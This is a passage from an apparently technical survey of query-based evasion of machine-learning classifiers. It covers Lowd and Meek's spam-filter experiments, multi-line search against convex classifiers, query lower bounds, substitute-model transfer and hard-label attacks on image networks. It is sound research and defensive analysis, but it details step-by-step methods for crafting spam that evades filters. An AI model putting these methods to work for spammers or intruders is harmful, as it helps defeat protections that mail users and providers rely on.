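The final message never costs more than twice the MAC. To prove this, suppose the search stopped at a message with more than twice as many changes as the minimum-cost message. Apart from the changes the two messages share, the minimum-cost message has *m* changes, which together lower the score by *U*, and the one the search found has more than 2*m*.

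1. The search could not undo any single change. So if one of its own changes is left out, the rest must lower the score by less than *U*, or the message would still get through.
2. Among the rest are at least 2*m* changes, enough to form *m* pairs. Together the pairs lower the score by less than *U*, so the weakest pair lowers it by less than *U*/*m*.
3. The *m* changes in the cheapest message lower the score by *U*/*m* on average, so the best of them lowers it by at least that much.
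4. Replacing the weakest pair with that one change therefore makes the score lower still. The message gets through with one change fewer, so the search should not have stopped.

The search can still miss the minimum. Suppose the spammer has to lower the score by 10 points, and the possible changes lower it by 5, 5, 4, 3 and 3. If the search reaches the last three, it can't undo any of them, and replacing two of them with a 5-point change leaves it at least one point short. It stops with three changes, which is 1.5 times the minimum of two.

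The argument also works only if all changes cost the same. If misspelling the product's name costs three times as much as adding a word, replacing two added words with one misspelling raises the total cost. Lowd and Meek prove the factor of two only for uniform costs.

### Spam filters in practice

Lowd and Meek tested the second algorithm on two filters trained on their Hotmail messages: a naive Bayes model, which treats each word as a separate piece of evidence, and a maximum entropy model, also called logistic regression. They set both thresholds so that the filters flagged 10% of legitimate test mail. This is stricter than most users would accept, although some of that 10% was due to volunteers labelling their mail inconsistently. A more lenient filter would have had a higher threshold and been easier to evade.

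The simulated spammer didn't know all 290,000 features. It could change a message by adding or removing words on one of three lists: 23,000 English dictionary words, the 1,000 English words most common in the training mail, or 1,000 English words chosen at random. Each change added 1 to the adversarial cost. Lowd and Meek ran the search 1,000 times for each combination of filter and list, each time starting from one spam message and one legitimate email. They compared the results with the true MAC, which they could calculate because they had the weights.

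They also made the algorithm more efficient. For a message with 100 changes and a list of 900 other words, trying every two-for-one swap would take about 4.5 million tests. The improved version records which changes have failed and never tries them again. It also splits the current changes into pairs and tests only those pairs, since at least one pair must be average or worse. The guarantee of twice the minimum still holds.

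| Word list and filter | Median changes | Most changes | Median cost relative to MAC | Highest cost relative to MAC | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, naive Bayes | 23 | 723 | 1.136 | 1.5 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Dictionary, maximum entropy | 10 | 49 | 1.167 | 1.5 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Common words, naive Bayes | 34 | 761 | 1.105 | 1.5 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
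| Common words, maximum entropy | 12 | 72 | 1.108 | 1.5 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| Random words, naive Bayes | 31 | 759 | 1.120 | 1.5 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Random words, maximum entropy | 12 | 64 | 1.158 | 1.5 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

In every setting, the median cost was within 17% of the minimum, and no message had a cost more than 1.5 times the minimum. The median number of queries was between 5 and 25 per word on the list, far below the polynomial bound. A short list worked almost as well as the full dictionary. Against the maximum entropy filter, a list of 1,000 random words led to a median of 12 changes, compared with 10 for the full dictionary, and required about a thirteenth of the queries.

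The maximum entropy filter could be evaded with fewer changes because more of its words had large weights. In the naive Bayes filter, the evidence was spread more thinly across words, and in the worst cases the spammer had to change over 700 of them. A message altered that much may no longer work as an advertisement, even if the number of changes is close to the minimum needed. A provider would therefore care more about the MAC itself than about the ratio to it, which measures how good the search is.

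These figures exclude the runs in which the search failed at its first step, finding a sign witness by swapping words between the two messages. In 16.3% of the naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of the maximum entropy runs, no swap in the body of the message changed the label, probably because other features, such as the subject line, outweighed the body. If these runs count as failures, the search against the maximum entropy filter with the dictionary list came within 17% of the minimum in about 36% of all runs, instead of half. Lowd and Meek expected that a real spammer could usually fix the problem by altering the subject line or starting from a different pair of messages.

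Even 9,000 test messages are a lot to send for one advertisement, and a provider might notice them. Lowd and Meek designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse, and they note that a spammer who knows something about email needs far fewer queries. Their paper *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* uses the same data to study a simpler approach, which only adds words typical of legitimate mail. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) summarises that paper's finding that a relatively small number of easily identified words could get about half of the blocked spam through.

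## Evading convex classifiers and the lower bounds on queries

A linear filter separates flagged messages from permitted ones with a flat boundary, and Lowd and Meek's attack works by measuring that boundary's tilt. The tilt of a curved boundary varies, so measuring it at one point is not enough. Nelson and colleagues found attacks that work on a much larger family of filters without measuring the tilt. They also found the first strong lower bounds on the number of queries evasion requires, but only for some cost functions.

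A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as in a disc but not a crescent. A convex-inducing classifier splits the space of inputs into two parts, at least one of which is convex. A linear classifier has a flat boundary, so both parts are convex. An anomaly detector has a convex permitted region if it draws a sphere around normal network traffic and flags everything outside it, or if it fits a bell-shaped distribution to normal data and flags whatever is too improbable. A filter that flags a message only if it fails several linear tests at once has a convex flagged region. But a filter that permits both short personal notes and long newsletters, and flags everything around and between them, is not convex-inducing because neither region is convex.

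### Why evading is easier than learning

Goyal and Rademacher (2009), in *Learning convex bodies is hard*, start from the *n*-dimensional version of an octahedron, which has 2*n* corners but 2^*n* faces. They add a pyramid to each face in an arbitrary subset, keeping the pyramids low enough that the whole shape stays convex. A query can reveal whether one particular pyramid is there, but it gives no information about the others. With 50 features, there are about 10¹⁵ faces to check.

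Suppose this shape is the flagged region, the spammer's ideal message is at its centre, and each unit of change costs 1. Every corner and every point on a bare face then has a cost of 1, and the pyramids only push the boundary outwards between the corners. Whichever pyramids are present, a message just beyond any corner gets through at a cost of barely more than 1, and no message with a cost below 1 does. The spammer can thus find the minimal adversarial cost (MAC) without learning anything about the 10¹⁵ faces.

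Missing all the pyramids would be a small error in this example, because together they add only about 2% to the volume. Goyal and Rademacher make the error larger by combining many such shapes into one of higher dimension. They prove that the number of queries needed to learn a convex region in *D* dimensions to within a fixed small error grows exponentially with √D. This holds even if the learner uses randomness and also receives random points from the region.

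### Checking the corners

For the rest of this section, the features can take any value, the spammer can test any combination of them, and the filter doesn't change during the attack. We start with the weighted L1 cost that Lowd and Meek used, which multiplies the size of each feature's change by that feature's weight and adds up the results.

All messages with cost at most *C* form a cost ball around the ideal message *s*. With two features, the ball is a diamond. With *D* features, it has 2*D* corners. At each corner, only one feature differs from *s*, and it is moved up or down as far as *C* allows. That distance is C/cᵢ, where cᵢ is the cost of changing the feature by one unit.

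If the flagged region is convex and contains all the corners, it contains the whole ball:

1. Take any message *x* that costs exactly *C*. It spends a share αᵢ = cᵢ|xᵢ − sᵢ|/C of the budget on feature *i*, and the shares add up to 1.
2. The message *x* is the average of the corners it moves towards, weighted by these shares. Corner *i* moves its feature by C/cᵢ, and αᵢ times that is |xᵢ − sᵢ|, the change *x* makes.
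3. A convex region that contains a set of points also contains every weighted average of them, so the filter flags *x*.
4. Any cheaper message lies on a line between the ideal message, which the filter flags, and some message that costs *C*. The filter therefore flags it too.

If both weights are 1 and the limit is 4, for example, the message (1, 3) is one quarter of the corner (4, 0) plus three quarters of the corner (0, 4).

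So 2*D* queries determine whether the MAC is above or below a trial cost *C*. If the filter flags every corner, the MAC is at least *C*. If any corner gets through, the MAC is at most *C*, and the spammer has a message with that cost. It follows that the best plan is to change a single feature, as it was for linear filters.

### Multi-line search

The search starts with a lower bound C⁺ and an upper bound C⁻ on the MAC. The spammer tests the corners at the geometric mean of the two bounds, √(C⁺C⁻), replaces one of the bounds, and repeats until C⁻ is at most (1 + τ) times C⁺. The lowest-cost message found is then a τ-IMAC, meaning its cost is at most (1 + τ) times the MAC.

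To save queries, the spammer stops testing a trial cost as soon as one corner gets through, then drops every direction whose corner the filter flagged at that cost. Convexity guarantees that the filter also flags everything between the ideal message and a flagged corner, so no lower-cost message in those directions can get through.

Suppose a filter flags every message with |x₁| ≤ 3 and |x₂| ≤ 5. The ideal message is at (0, 0), both features have weight 1, the starting bounds are 1 and 16, and τ is 0.2.

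| Step | Bounds | Trial cost | Tests | What the spammer learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 16 | 4 | (0, 4) and (0, −4) flagged, (4, 0) gets through | MAC at most 4; drop both directions of x₂ |
| 2 | 1 and 4 | 2 | (2, 0) and (−2, 0) flagged | MAC at least 2 |
| 3 | 2 and 4 | 2.83 | (2.83, 0) and (−2.83, 0) flagged | MAC at least 2.83 |
| 4 | 2.83 and 4 | 3.36 | (3.36, 0) gets through | MAC at most 3.36 |

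The bounds now differ by a factor of 1.19, so the search stops after four steps and eight queries. The message (3.36, 0) has a cost 12% above the true minimum of 3.

The number of steps is

L = log₂[ log(C⁻/C⁺) / log(1 + τ) ]

rounded up. Each step takes at most 2*D* queries, for a total of at most 2*DL*, or 16 in the example. *L* grows very slowly. With starting bounds a factor of 1,000 apart, seven steps get within 10% of the minimum and 17 get within 0.01%.

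A real spammer may not know a lower bound. Nelson and colleagues find one by dividing the upper bound by 2, then 4, then 16, squaring the divisor each time until all the remaining corners are flagged. From 16 this gives trial costs of 8, 4 and 1, and 1 is the lower bound used above. A spammer who has no legitimate email to start from can search upwards in the same way. The guarantee fails if changing some feature has zero cost, because a zero-cost way past the filter might then exist at any distance.

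Linear filters have a convex flagged region, so the same search evades them without estimating any weights. For these filters, Nelson and colleagues suggest a shortcut that tests each feature only in the direction in which the known legitimate email differs from the ideal message. This shortcut can miss the lowest-cost evasion. In the earlier example, a linear filter scores exclamation marks, links and paragraphs, and the ideal message has 3 marks, 2 links and 5 paragraphs. If the costs stay the same but the legitimate email now has 4 marks, no links and 6 paragraphs, the shortcut only tests adding marks, although removing two is the lowest-cost evasion, at a cost of 2. The best evasion it could find is adding four paragraphs, at a cost of 4. Testing both directions avoids the problem and at most doubles the number of queries.

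### Searching one direction first

Multi-line search does badly when the flagged region is about equally wide in every direction. The classifier then labels all the corners the same way, so the spammer can't drop any direction, and each step that raises the lower bound takes the full 2*D* queries. On such a region, the spammer does better to run a complete binary search in one direction and then check the result once in each of the others. But that plan fails on regions where the boundary is closer in each new direction than in the last, because the spammer has to keep restarting the search.

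K-step multi-line search is a compromise:

1. The spammer picks one direction and runs *K* steps of binary search along it, which gives a new candidate for each bound.
2. The spammer tests every other remaining direction at the candidate lower bound, stopping if a message gets through.
3. If the filter flags them all, both candidates hold, and the search has made *K* steps of progress.
4. If one gets through, its cost becomes the new upper bound. The spammer drops every direction that the filter flagged at that cost, which includes at least the one from step 1.

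Each round therefore either makes *K* steps of progress or removes a direction. Rounds of the first kind can happen at most L/K times, rounded up, and each takes fewer than K + 2D queries. Rounds of the second kind can happen at most 2D − 1 times, and each takes *K* queries plus one for every direction it removes. Adding these up gives a total of at most

L + (⌈L/K⌉ + K + 1) × 2D

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. The best choice of *K* is about √L, and the number of queries then grows as L + √L × D instead of L × D.

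The improvement matters only when the spammer wants great precision. With 1,000 features and starting bounds a factor of 1,000 apart, getting within 10% of the minimum takes at most 14,000 queries with the simple search and 14,007 with the K-step search. To get within 0.01%, the simple search may take 34,000 queries and the K-step search about 20,000. Few spammers would care about the difference between 10% and 0.01%, so the simple search is usually good enough.

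### How few queries could be enough

Another search might use fewer queries, but not many fewer. In *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) prove that if the flagged region is convex, every method needs at least the larger of *D* and *L* queries in the worst case. To prove this, they construct two filters that answer all the spammer's queries identically but share no near-optimal message.

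Suppose the spammer makes fewer than *D* queries. Two filters with different MACs could then give the same answers to all of them. The first flags everything that costs less than C⁻. The second flags only the smallest convex region that contains the flagged queries and the ball of cost C⁺, which the spammer already knew to be flagged. Because there are fewer than *D* queries, some direction is at right angles to all the flagged ones, and in that direction the second region extends no further than the ball. The MAC is therefore C⁻ for the first filter and C⁺ for the second.

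The other part of the bound comes from the binary search. Whatever trial cost the spammer chooses, one of the two possible answers leaves at least half of the range to search, on a logarithmic scale. If the filter returns that answer every time, the spammer needs all *L* steps.

With 1,000 features and a tolerance of 10%, the true worst case is therefore between 1,000 and 14,000 queries. If a filter has hundreds of thousands of features, an attacker could need hundreds of thousands of queries to guarantee a near-optimal message. That gives the provider a little reassurance, but it is only a modest obstacle for someone with automated accounts.

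### When the permitted region is convex

For an anomaly detector, the permitted region is usually the convex one, and then checking corners doesn't work. Suppose a detector permits only the inputs in a disc of radius 2 around (5, 5), and the attacker's ideal input is at (0, 0). Every corner of every cost ball lies on an axis, and both axes are at least 3 units from the disc, so the detector would reject every corner the attacker tested. The lowest-cost permitted input is near (3.59, 3.59), at a cost of 7.17, and reaching it means changing both features.

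Nelson and colleagues use a randomised method that Bertsimas and Vempala had published in 2004. For a given trial cost *C*, it tests whether the permitted region and the cost ball overlap:

1. The attacker starts from the known permitted input and restricts the search to a bounded area that is certain to include everything cheaper.
2. The attacker takes a random walk through the permitted region. Each step picks a random direction, uses queries to find a range that covers the permitted part of that line, and jumps to a random permitted point on it. After about D³ steps, the position is close to a uniformly random point of the region.
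3. The attacker collects about *D* such points. If any of them costs *C* or less, the test is over.
4. Otherwise, the attacker averages half of the points to estimate the centre of the region, and cuts the region in two with a flat plane through that centre. The plane has every cheaper input on one side, so the attacker discards the other side.
5. The attacker repeats this with the smaller region.

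The cut itself needs no queries, because attackers know their own costs. In the example, the centre is near (5, 5) and every cheaper input has x₁ + x₂ below 10, so the cut removes half of the disc. With high probability, each cut removes at least a third of the volume. Once the remaining region is as small as the overlap with the cost ball could reasonably be, the process would have found any overlap, so the attacker concludes that there is none. With 100 features and a permitted region whose outer and inner radii differ by a factor of 1,000, reaching that point takes about 1,700 cuts.

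Multiplying *D* rounds by *D* points and *D*³ steps gives about *D*⁵ queries, ignoring logarithms and constants. A binary search over the trial cost then finds a near-optimal input with high probability.

The random walk is slow in a needle-shaped region because most random directions hit the sides almost immediately. The attacker therefore keeps a set of earlier points and chooses directions based on how they are spread out, so that most steps follow the long axis. Preparing the first set takes about D⁴ queries. *Tight Bounds for Learning Polyhedra with a Margin* (2026) cites a newer, faster sampler that draws an almost uniformly random point from a convex region with about D^3.5 queries. Drawing all D² points from scratch would still take about D^5.5 queries, so this sampler doesn't lower the total by itself.

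The method counts as efficient because D⁵ is a fixed power of *D*, but it is hardly practical. It needs ten billion queries for 100 features and 10¹⁵ for 1,000 features, which would take 32 years at a million queries a second. But nobody has shown that an attacker couldn't succeed with far fewer queries using another method, so a provider can't rely on the D⁵ figure as protection.

### Costs measured in a straight line

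The protective result concerns a convex flagged region and a different cost, the L2 cost, which is the ordinary straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). Spreading a change over many features keeps the L2 cost low. For example, changing 100 features by one unit each has an L1 cost of 100 but an L2 cost of 10.

Under L1 cost, some change to a single feature was always at least as good as any combination. Under L2 cost, the cheapest message may combine changes to every feature, and the number of combinations worth checking explodes. Nelson and colleagues prove that any attacker who wants a guarantee of at most (1 + τ) times the MAC needs, in the worst case, at least

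r^((D−2)/2) queries, where r = (1 + τ)² / ((1 + τ)² − 1)

The proof again uses two filters that the spammer can't tell apart, this time with a sphere:

1. The first filter flags everything closer to the ideal message than *R*, the cost of the best message the spammer has so far. Its flagged region is a ball, and its MAC is *R*.
2. The second filter flags only the smallest convex region that contains the spammer's flagged queries. It gives the same answers.
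3. Push each flagged query straight outwards until it reaches the sphere. This can only enlarge the second region. If some patch of the sphere has no query in it, the region ends in front of that patch, and a flat plane can slice the patch off.
4. If the patch reaches out to an angle φ from its middle, as seen from the centre of the ball, that plane is at a distance of R cos φ. A message just beyond the plane gets past the second filter at that cost.
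5. To rule out a message cheaper than R/(1 + τ), the spammer must leave no patch empty whose angle has a cosine of 1/(1 + τ). The queries therefore have to cover the whole sphere with caps of that size.
6. Covering a sphere in *D* dimensions takes at least (1/sin φ)^(D−2) caps. For this angle, 1/sin²φ equals *r*, which gives the bound.

For a tolerance of 10%, the angle is about 25 degrees. On a circle, eight evenly spaced queries are enough. A cap of that angle is 0.42 times as wide as the sphere, and each extra dimension reduces its share of the surface by roughly that factor. In 100 dimensions, it takes an astronomical number of caps to cover the sphere.

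The L1 ball avoids this because, unlike a sphere, it has corners, and the convex hull of its 2*D* corners is the whole ball.

| Highest cost the attacker accepts | 10 features | 100 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times the MAC | 1,100 | 2 × 10³⁷ | 3 × 10³⁷⁹ |
| 2 times the MAC | 4 | 1.3 million | 2 × 10⁶² |
| 3 times the MAC | 2 | 320 | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| 10 times the MAC | 2 | 2 | 150 |

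Where these numbers fall below *D* or *L*, the earlier bound applies instead. In the last row, an attacker facing 100 features therefore still needs at least 100 queries, provided the starting bounds differ by more than a factor of ten.

The drop in the last row is real, because a known attack nearly matches that bound. The spammer can run the ordinary multi-line search along the axes, as if the cost were still L1. If the filter flags all 2*D* axis points at a distance *R*, it also flags every message within R/√D, so the result is at most √D times worse than it would be under L1 cost. With 100 features and starting bounds a factor of 1,000 apart, 1,400 queries guarantee a message within 11 times the minimum cost, while guaranteeing one within 1.1 times the minimum takes more than 10³⁷ queries.

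### Other ways of measuring cost

L1 and L2 belong to a family of costs calculated by raising the size of each change to a power *p*, adding the results and taking the *p*th root. As *p* grows, the largest change counts for more, and at *p* = ∞ the cost is the largest single change. The table summarises what Nelson and colleagues established for the whole family. "Exponential" means that no method can avoid exponential growth in *D*.

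| Cost | Flagged region convex | Permitted region convex |
|---|---|---|
| *p* below 1 | Efficient for every τ, by checking corners | Hard in general, because the cost is not convex |
| *p* = 1 | Efficient for every τ, by checking corners | Efficient for every τ, by random walk |
| *p* above 1 | Exponential for τ below 2^((p−1)/p) − 1; efficient for τ above D^((p−1)/p) − 1 | Efficient for every τ, by random walk |
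| *p* = 2 | Exponential for every fixed τ; efficient for τ above √D − 1 | Efficient for every τ, by random walk |
| *p* = ∞ | Exponential for τ below 1; efficient for τ above D − 1 | Efficient for every τ, by random walk |

For *p* above 1, it is mostly unknown whether tolerances between the two thresholds require exponentially many queries. At *p* = 1.5 with 100 features, for example, evasion requires exponentially many queries at tolerances below 26% but not above 364%.

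For *p* = ∞, the cost ball is a cube with 2^*D* corners, one for each way of moving every feature up or down. A flagged region that fills the cube except for one sliced-off corner has a lower MAC than one that fills the whole cube, and the spammer can detect the difference only by testing points near that corner. With 100 features and a tolerance of 10%, the spammer needs at least 7 × 10¹⁶ queries.

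L1 is the only cost with an efficient attack at every tolerance, whichever of the classifier's two regions is convex. A spammer who doesn't know which region is convex can run the search for each case.

### Whom the exponential bound protects

The bound of 10³⁷ queries applies to the whole family of filters with a convex flagged region, so it is not necessarily the number needed to evade a particular provider's filter. Every search method needs that many queries against some filter in the family, but that filter might be one that nobody uses. Linear filters also belong to the family, and they are easy to evade under L2 cost. The spammer measures the relative weights with about one line search per feature, as Lowd and Meek did, and then calculates the nearest permitted message. Even a filter whose flagged region is a ball is easy to evade if the spammer knows that it is a ball, because 101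 well-chosen points on the boundary determine a sphere in 100 dimensions. The problem is hard because the spammer knows only that the region is convex. A provider who publishes the type of filter, or uses a standard one, loses most of that protection.

The bound also counts the queries needed for certainty, which spammers may not want. In the proof, the filter that answers the queries is the ball, and against the ball the spammer's starting message already has the lowest possible cost. The 10³⁷ queries would only confirm this. A spammer who stops early risks overpaying, but at a tolerance of 10% the bound only establishes a risk of overpaying by slightly more than 10%. The middle rows of the table are more useful to a defender. If paying three times the minimum would make a spam campaign unprofitable, then the 3 × 10²⁵ queries needed for 1,000 features are a serious barrier, at least in the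 worst case, but a spammer who can accept ten times the minimum faces hardly any barrier.

The cost function describes the attacker's losses, so the provider can't choose it. Nelson and colleagues regard L1 as the natural cost for spam, where each altered word separately damages the message, and under L1 cost the attacker no longer needs exponentially many queries. The same is true for anomaly detectors that enclose normal behaviour in a convex region, even under L2 cost, because the random walk works for both.

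In other respects the theory assumes too much in the spammer's favor. Multi-line search requires real emails with exact feature values such as (3.36, 0). It is also conspicuous, because every query is the spammer's ideal message with one feature altered, and a provider that logs incoming mail could work out what the spammer is trying to send. Nelson and colleagues left open whether an attacker can still search efficiently when the filter keeps learning from the queries.

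## Evasion by query beyond convex classifiers

The theory of convex classifiers assumes an unusual spammer, who can test any combination of feature values, always gets an exact label from a filter that never changes, and keeps searching even after finding a message that is good enough. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues' *Classifier Evasion* (2010) listed ten open questions, half of them about what happens when assumptions like these fail. Some of the changes help the provider, but those that help the spammer tend to matter more.

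### Real messages and acceptable costs

A search for near-optimal evasion may need to test a particular combination of feature values, but a spammer can only test it by sending an email. If a filter measures a message's length and counts its links, many different emails have the same values, and no email has 40 links and 20 characters. Even a spammer who knows exactly how the filter computes its features has to write an email that has those values or comes close. This is harder for a spammer who has to guess the features. Huang and colleagues conclude that near-optimal evasion takes more queries in practice than the theory suggests.

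The spammer can gain far more by aiming for an acceptable cost rather than a near-minimal one. Huang and colleagues therefore suggest asking how much a fixed number of queries can be expected to reduce the cost.

For continuous features, a few queries can help the spammer, whatever the filter's shape. The spammer uses binary search to find a point where the label changes on the straight line from the ideal message to a legitimate one. Ten queries locate such a point to within a thousandth of the line's length. If it is a third of the way along, the spammer has found a message almost two thirds closer to the ideal than the legitimate one. A much closer message may exist in another direction, but the spammer may not need it.

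### Scores and home-made copies

A filter that returns its score reveals much more than one that returns only a label. Nelson and colleagues note that if the score is linear in *D* features, *D* + 1 queries are enough to solve for all the weights. With 1,000 features that is 1,001 queries, compared with up to 14,000 for a label-only search that gets within 10% of the minimum. Withholding the scores helps, but in the 2016 tests on logistic regression models it increased the number of queries an attacker needed only about fiftyfold.

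Spammers who have mail resembling the training data can also train a substitute filter on it. Nelson and colleagues suggest using the substitute's minimal adversarial cost (MAC) as the initial lower bound on the real filter's MAC. In the example with 1,000 features, starting with bounds a factor of 2 apart instead of 1,000 would reduce the maximum number of queries from 14,000 to 6,000. If the substitute's MAC is higher than the real filter's, though, the search may exclude the lowest-cost messages from the start.

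Attackers can also use a copy more directly, by finding an input that evades it and trying the same input on the target. Kumar and Mehta (2017), in *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning*, describe experiments by Papernot and colleagues, who made up inputs, had the target label them, and trained a copy on the results. Of the inputs they crafted against the copy, 84% fooled a network hosted by MetaMind, an online deep-learning service. With logistic regression as the copy, the figures were 96% for a model hosted by Amazon and 89% for one hosted by Google. Those models are old, and a high success rate doesn't mean the changes to the inputs were close to the smallest possible. But the results show that an attacker can do most of the searching on the copy, where the provider can't see it.

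### When the permitted region is in pieces

Convexity let the spammer draw conclusions about untested messages, because a filter that flagged every corner of a cost ball had to flag everything inside. Without convexity, a small region of permitted messages may lie beside the ideal one. With 100 features, a region a tenth as wide as the ball fills 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of its volume, so random tests will practically never hit it, and flagged messages elsewhere don't rule it out. Nelson and colleagues think efficient near-optimal search is impossible for such filters in general, unless the attacker can exploit their structure. A support vector machine with few support vectors might be an exception, because an attacker who finds those vectors can rebuild the classifier.

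Evasion can be similarly hard when features are only present or absent, even if the classifier just combines two linear tests. Lowd and Meek's 100-word filter passes a message that meets either test. One requires all 100 words. The other adds a point for each of 25 secret words, subtracts a point for each of the other 75, and requires a score of 25, so only the exact secret set passes it. Lowd and Meek's search comes within a factor of two of the minimum against any single linear filter, but against this combination a spammer may have to look through 10²³ sets of words.

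The filter is hard to evade because its features are yes-or-no. If they could take any value, the flagged region would be the overlap of two half-spaces, which is convex, and with starting bounds of 1 and 100 the spammer would get within 10% of the minimum in at most 1,200 queries. *On the hardness of evading combinations of linear classifiers* (Stevens and Lowd, 2013) studies this family of filters. The 100-word example does not show that combining a few linear filters is a defence, since a combination that also lets ordinary mail through may be much easier to evade.

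### Copying a filter from ordinary mail

*Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (Vorobeychik and Li, 2014) gives an argument that applies to filters of any shape. If the provider chose its filter from a family that some algorithm can learn efficiently, whatever the data look like, a spammer can run the same algorithm on ordinary messages labeled by the filter. The spammer's task is, if anything, easier than the provider's, because at least one filter in the family fits these labels perfectly. With enough messages, the spammer can therefore build a copy that disagrees with the filter as rarely as desired.

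Vorobeychik and Li tested this on Enron emails, with naive Bayes filters and support vector machines. Copies of the support vector machine were much closer to the original than copies of the naive Bayes filter were, largely because the support vector machine is the better learning algorithm, which helps the spammer as well as the provider.

The result does not settle, for practical purposes, which classifiers are easy to evade, though they regard it as doing so. The copy is accurate on average over ordinary messages, while evasion depends on what the filter does near one unusual message. Someone who watches the 100-word filter flag every email will copy it as "flag everything", which will almost always be right but will be useless to the spammer. A provider can safely conclude only that the way a filter treats typical mail won't stay secret for long.

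### Lower bounds for any learning algorithm

*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) also averages over inputs, but proves limits on the attacker. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the learning algorithm, the data distribution and the correct label of every input. Only the training data and any random choices made during training are secret. After its queries, the attacker must commit to a plan that shifts each possible input by at most a fixed distance. The query complexity is the smallest number of queries that lets some attacker cause, in 99% of training runs, at least half the errors that full knowledge of the classifier would allow.

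The general lower bound comes from counting. An attacker who asks *q* yes-or-no questions can receive at most 2^*q* different sequences of answers, and so can end up with at most 2^*q* different plans. Suppose no single plan works against more than a share β of the classifiers that training might have produced. Then the attacker's chance of success is at most 2^*q* × β, and reaching 99% requires

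q ≥ log₂(0.99/β)

If β is one in a million, this guarantees only 20 queries. Guaranteeing 1,000 requires that no plan work against more than about one in 10³⁰¹ of the possible classifiers. So a classifier is hard to attack in this sense if its mistakes could have been in an enormous number of different places.

One method with this property is the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. Głuch and Urbanke study it on points spread along two parallel line segments, one for each class. The boundary between the classes wiggles depending on which examples are nearby, so a query in one place gives no information about distant places. The number of queries the attacker needs grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples. An attacker could evade a straight-line classifier trained on the same data with two binary searches, regardless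 of the number of examples.

This result is of limited use to a mail provider. The nearest-neighbour bound applies to attackers who want a sufficiently large share of the achievable errors, and the theorem doesn't specify that share. More importantly, these attackers want errors everywhere at once, whereas a spammer with one message needs to explore only the boundary near it. Głuch and Urbanke acknowledge that attacking a given input is a separate question.

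Głuch and Urbanke's other main example is a small neural network that separates points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3. In earlier experiments with 500 dimensions and a million training examples, such a network had an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, yet shifting inputs by 0.18 fooled it about half the time. Its boundary is an ellipsoid, which takes about *d*² numbers to describe in *d* dimensions, so they expect roughly *d*² queries to be enough. They argue that at least about *d* are necessary, but they prove this only for a simplified version of the network's errors and rely on conjectures for the rest. Ignoring constants, this gives a range of 500 to 250,000 queries for the 500-dimensional network. As with a ball, the exponential bound for convex regions does not apply when the attacker knows the shape.

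They also prove that, for many learning algorithms, more accurate classifiers take more queries to attack. The guaranteed number of queries grows only logarithmically as the error rate falls. If an attacker with full knowledge could fool the classifier on half of all inputs, the guarantee is at best about 4 queries at an error rate of 1% and about 64 at an error rate of 10⁻²⁰.

### Label-only attacks on deep networks

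Most recent research on evasion by query concerns deep networks that classify images. Attacks that use only the predicted label are called hard-label attacks, and their cost function is usually the distance between the altered image and the original. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) explains that these attacks are difficult because the label changes only at the boundary between classes. Elsewhere, a small change to the image leaves the label the same, so the attacker can't tell which changes help.

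*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) outlines the usual two-stage method. The attacker first finds a point on the boundary, then repeatedly adjusts the direction from the original image so that the boundary is closer to the image along that direction. To choose an adjustment, the attacker needs to know how the boundary tilts, but each label shows only which side of the boundary a test point is on.

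A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose the attacker starts exactly on a locally flat boundary, tests 100 small random shifts, and combines them according to their labels. By a rough calculation, only about 2% of the resulting direction's length is perpendicular to the boundary, on average. Raising this to 30% takes about 23,000 tests.

A copy of the network can supply a much better starting guess. If the copy's steepest direction has a 30% overlap with the target's, it is worth about as much as those 23,000 labels. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) builds on this idea by combining directions from substitute models with random ones and using queries to find the best mixture. This is a practical answer to one of the questions from 2010, how an attacker's own classifier could best guide the search. *GuidedRay*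 (2026) studies label-only attacks that aim for one particular wrong label.

None of these searches is guaranteed to find a near-minimum, because the boundary of a deep network may come closer in a direction the attacker never tried. Full knowledge of the classifier doesn't remove the problem. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, simulate attackers who know the model and improve an input one feature at a time. Unless the model's score is convex, this leads only to a local minimum, where no small change helps but a distant alternative may be better for the attacker. They restart the search from random points to improve the odds. If 1% of starting points lead to the best solution, 459 restarts find it with 99% probability, but the attacker can't know that percentage.

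Researchers usually fix a budget of queries and count an attack as a failure if it finds no acceptable image within that budget. A successful attack proves that the minimal cost is at most the distance found, but a failed one proves nothing about that cost, since a better search might have succeeded with the same budget. To show that no small change works, a defender needs a certificate, which comes from analysing the model itself.

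### Randomised answers

If the filter sometimes answers at random, the MAC needs a new definition, because the same message may get through on Monday and not on Tuesday. Nelson and colleagues propose minimising

cost + λ × (probability that the filter flags the message)

where λ is the spammer's loss when a message fails. (The printed formula uses the probability of getting through, which must be a slip, since it would penalise success.) Suppose one message costs 2 and the filter flags it half the time, while another costs 5 and the filter flags it 5% of the time. With λ = 10, the totals are 7 and 5.5, so the second is better. With λ = 4, they are 4 and 5.2, and the spammer prefers to gamble on the first.

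Flipping some of the answers gives weak protection. If the filter gives the wrong label 10% of the time, independently on each query, the spammer can send every test message 21 times and take the majority answer. There is then about a 98% chance that all 14,000 answers in the earlier search are right. The attack takes 21 times as many messages, but the defense also makes the filter much less useful to the provider, because it now blocks a tenth of the legitimate mail it would have delivered.

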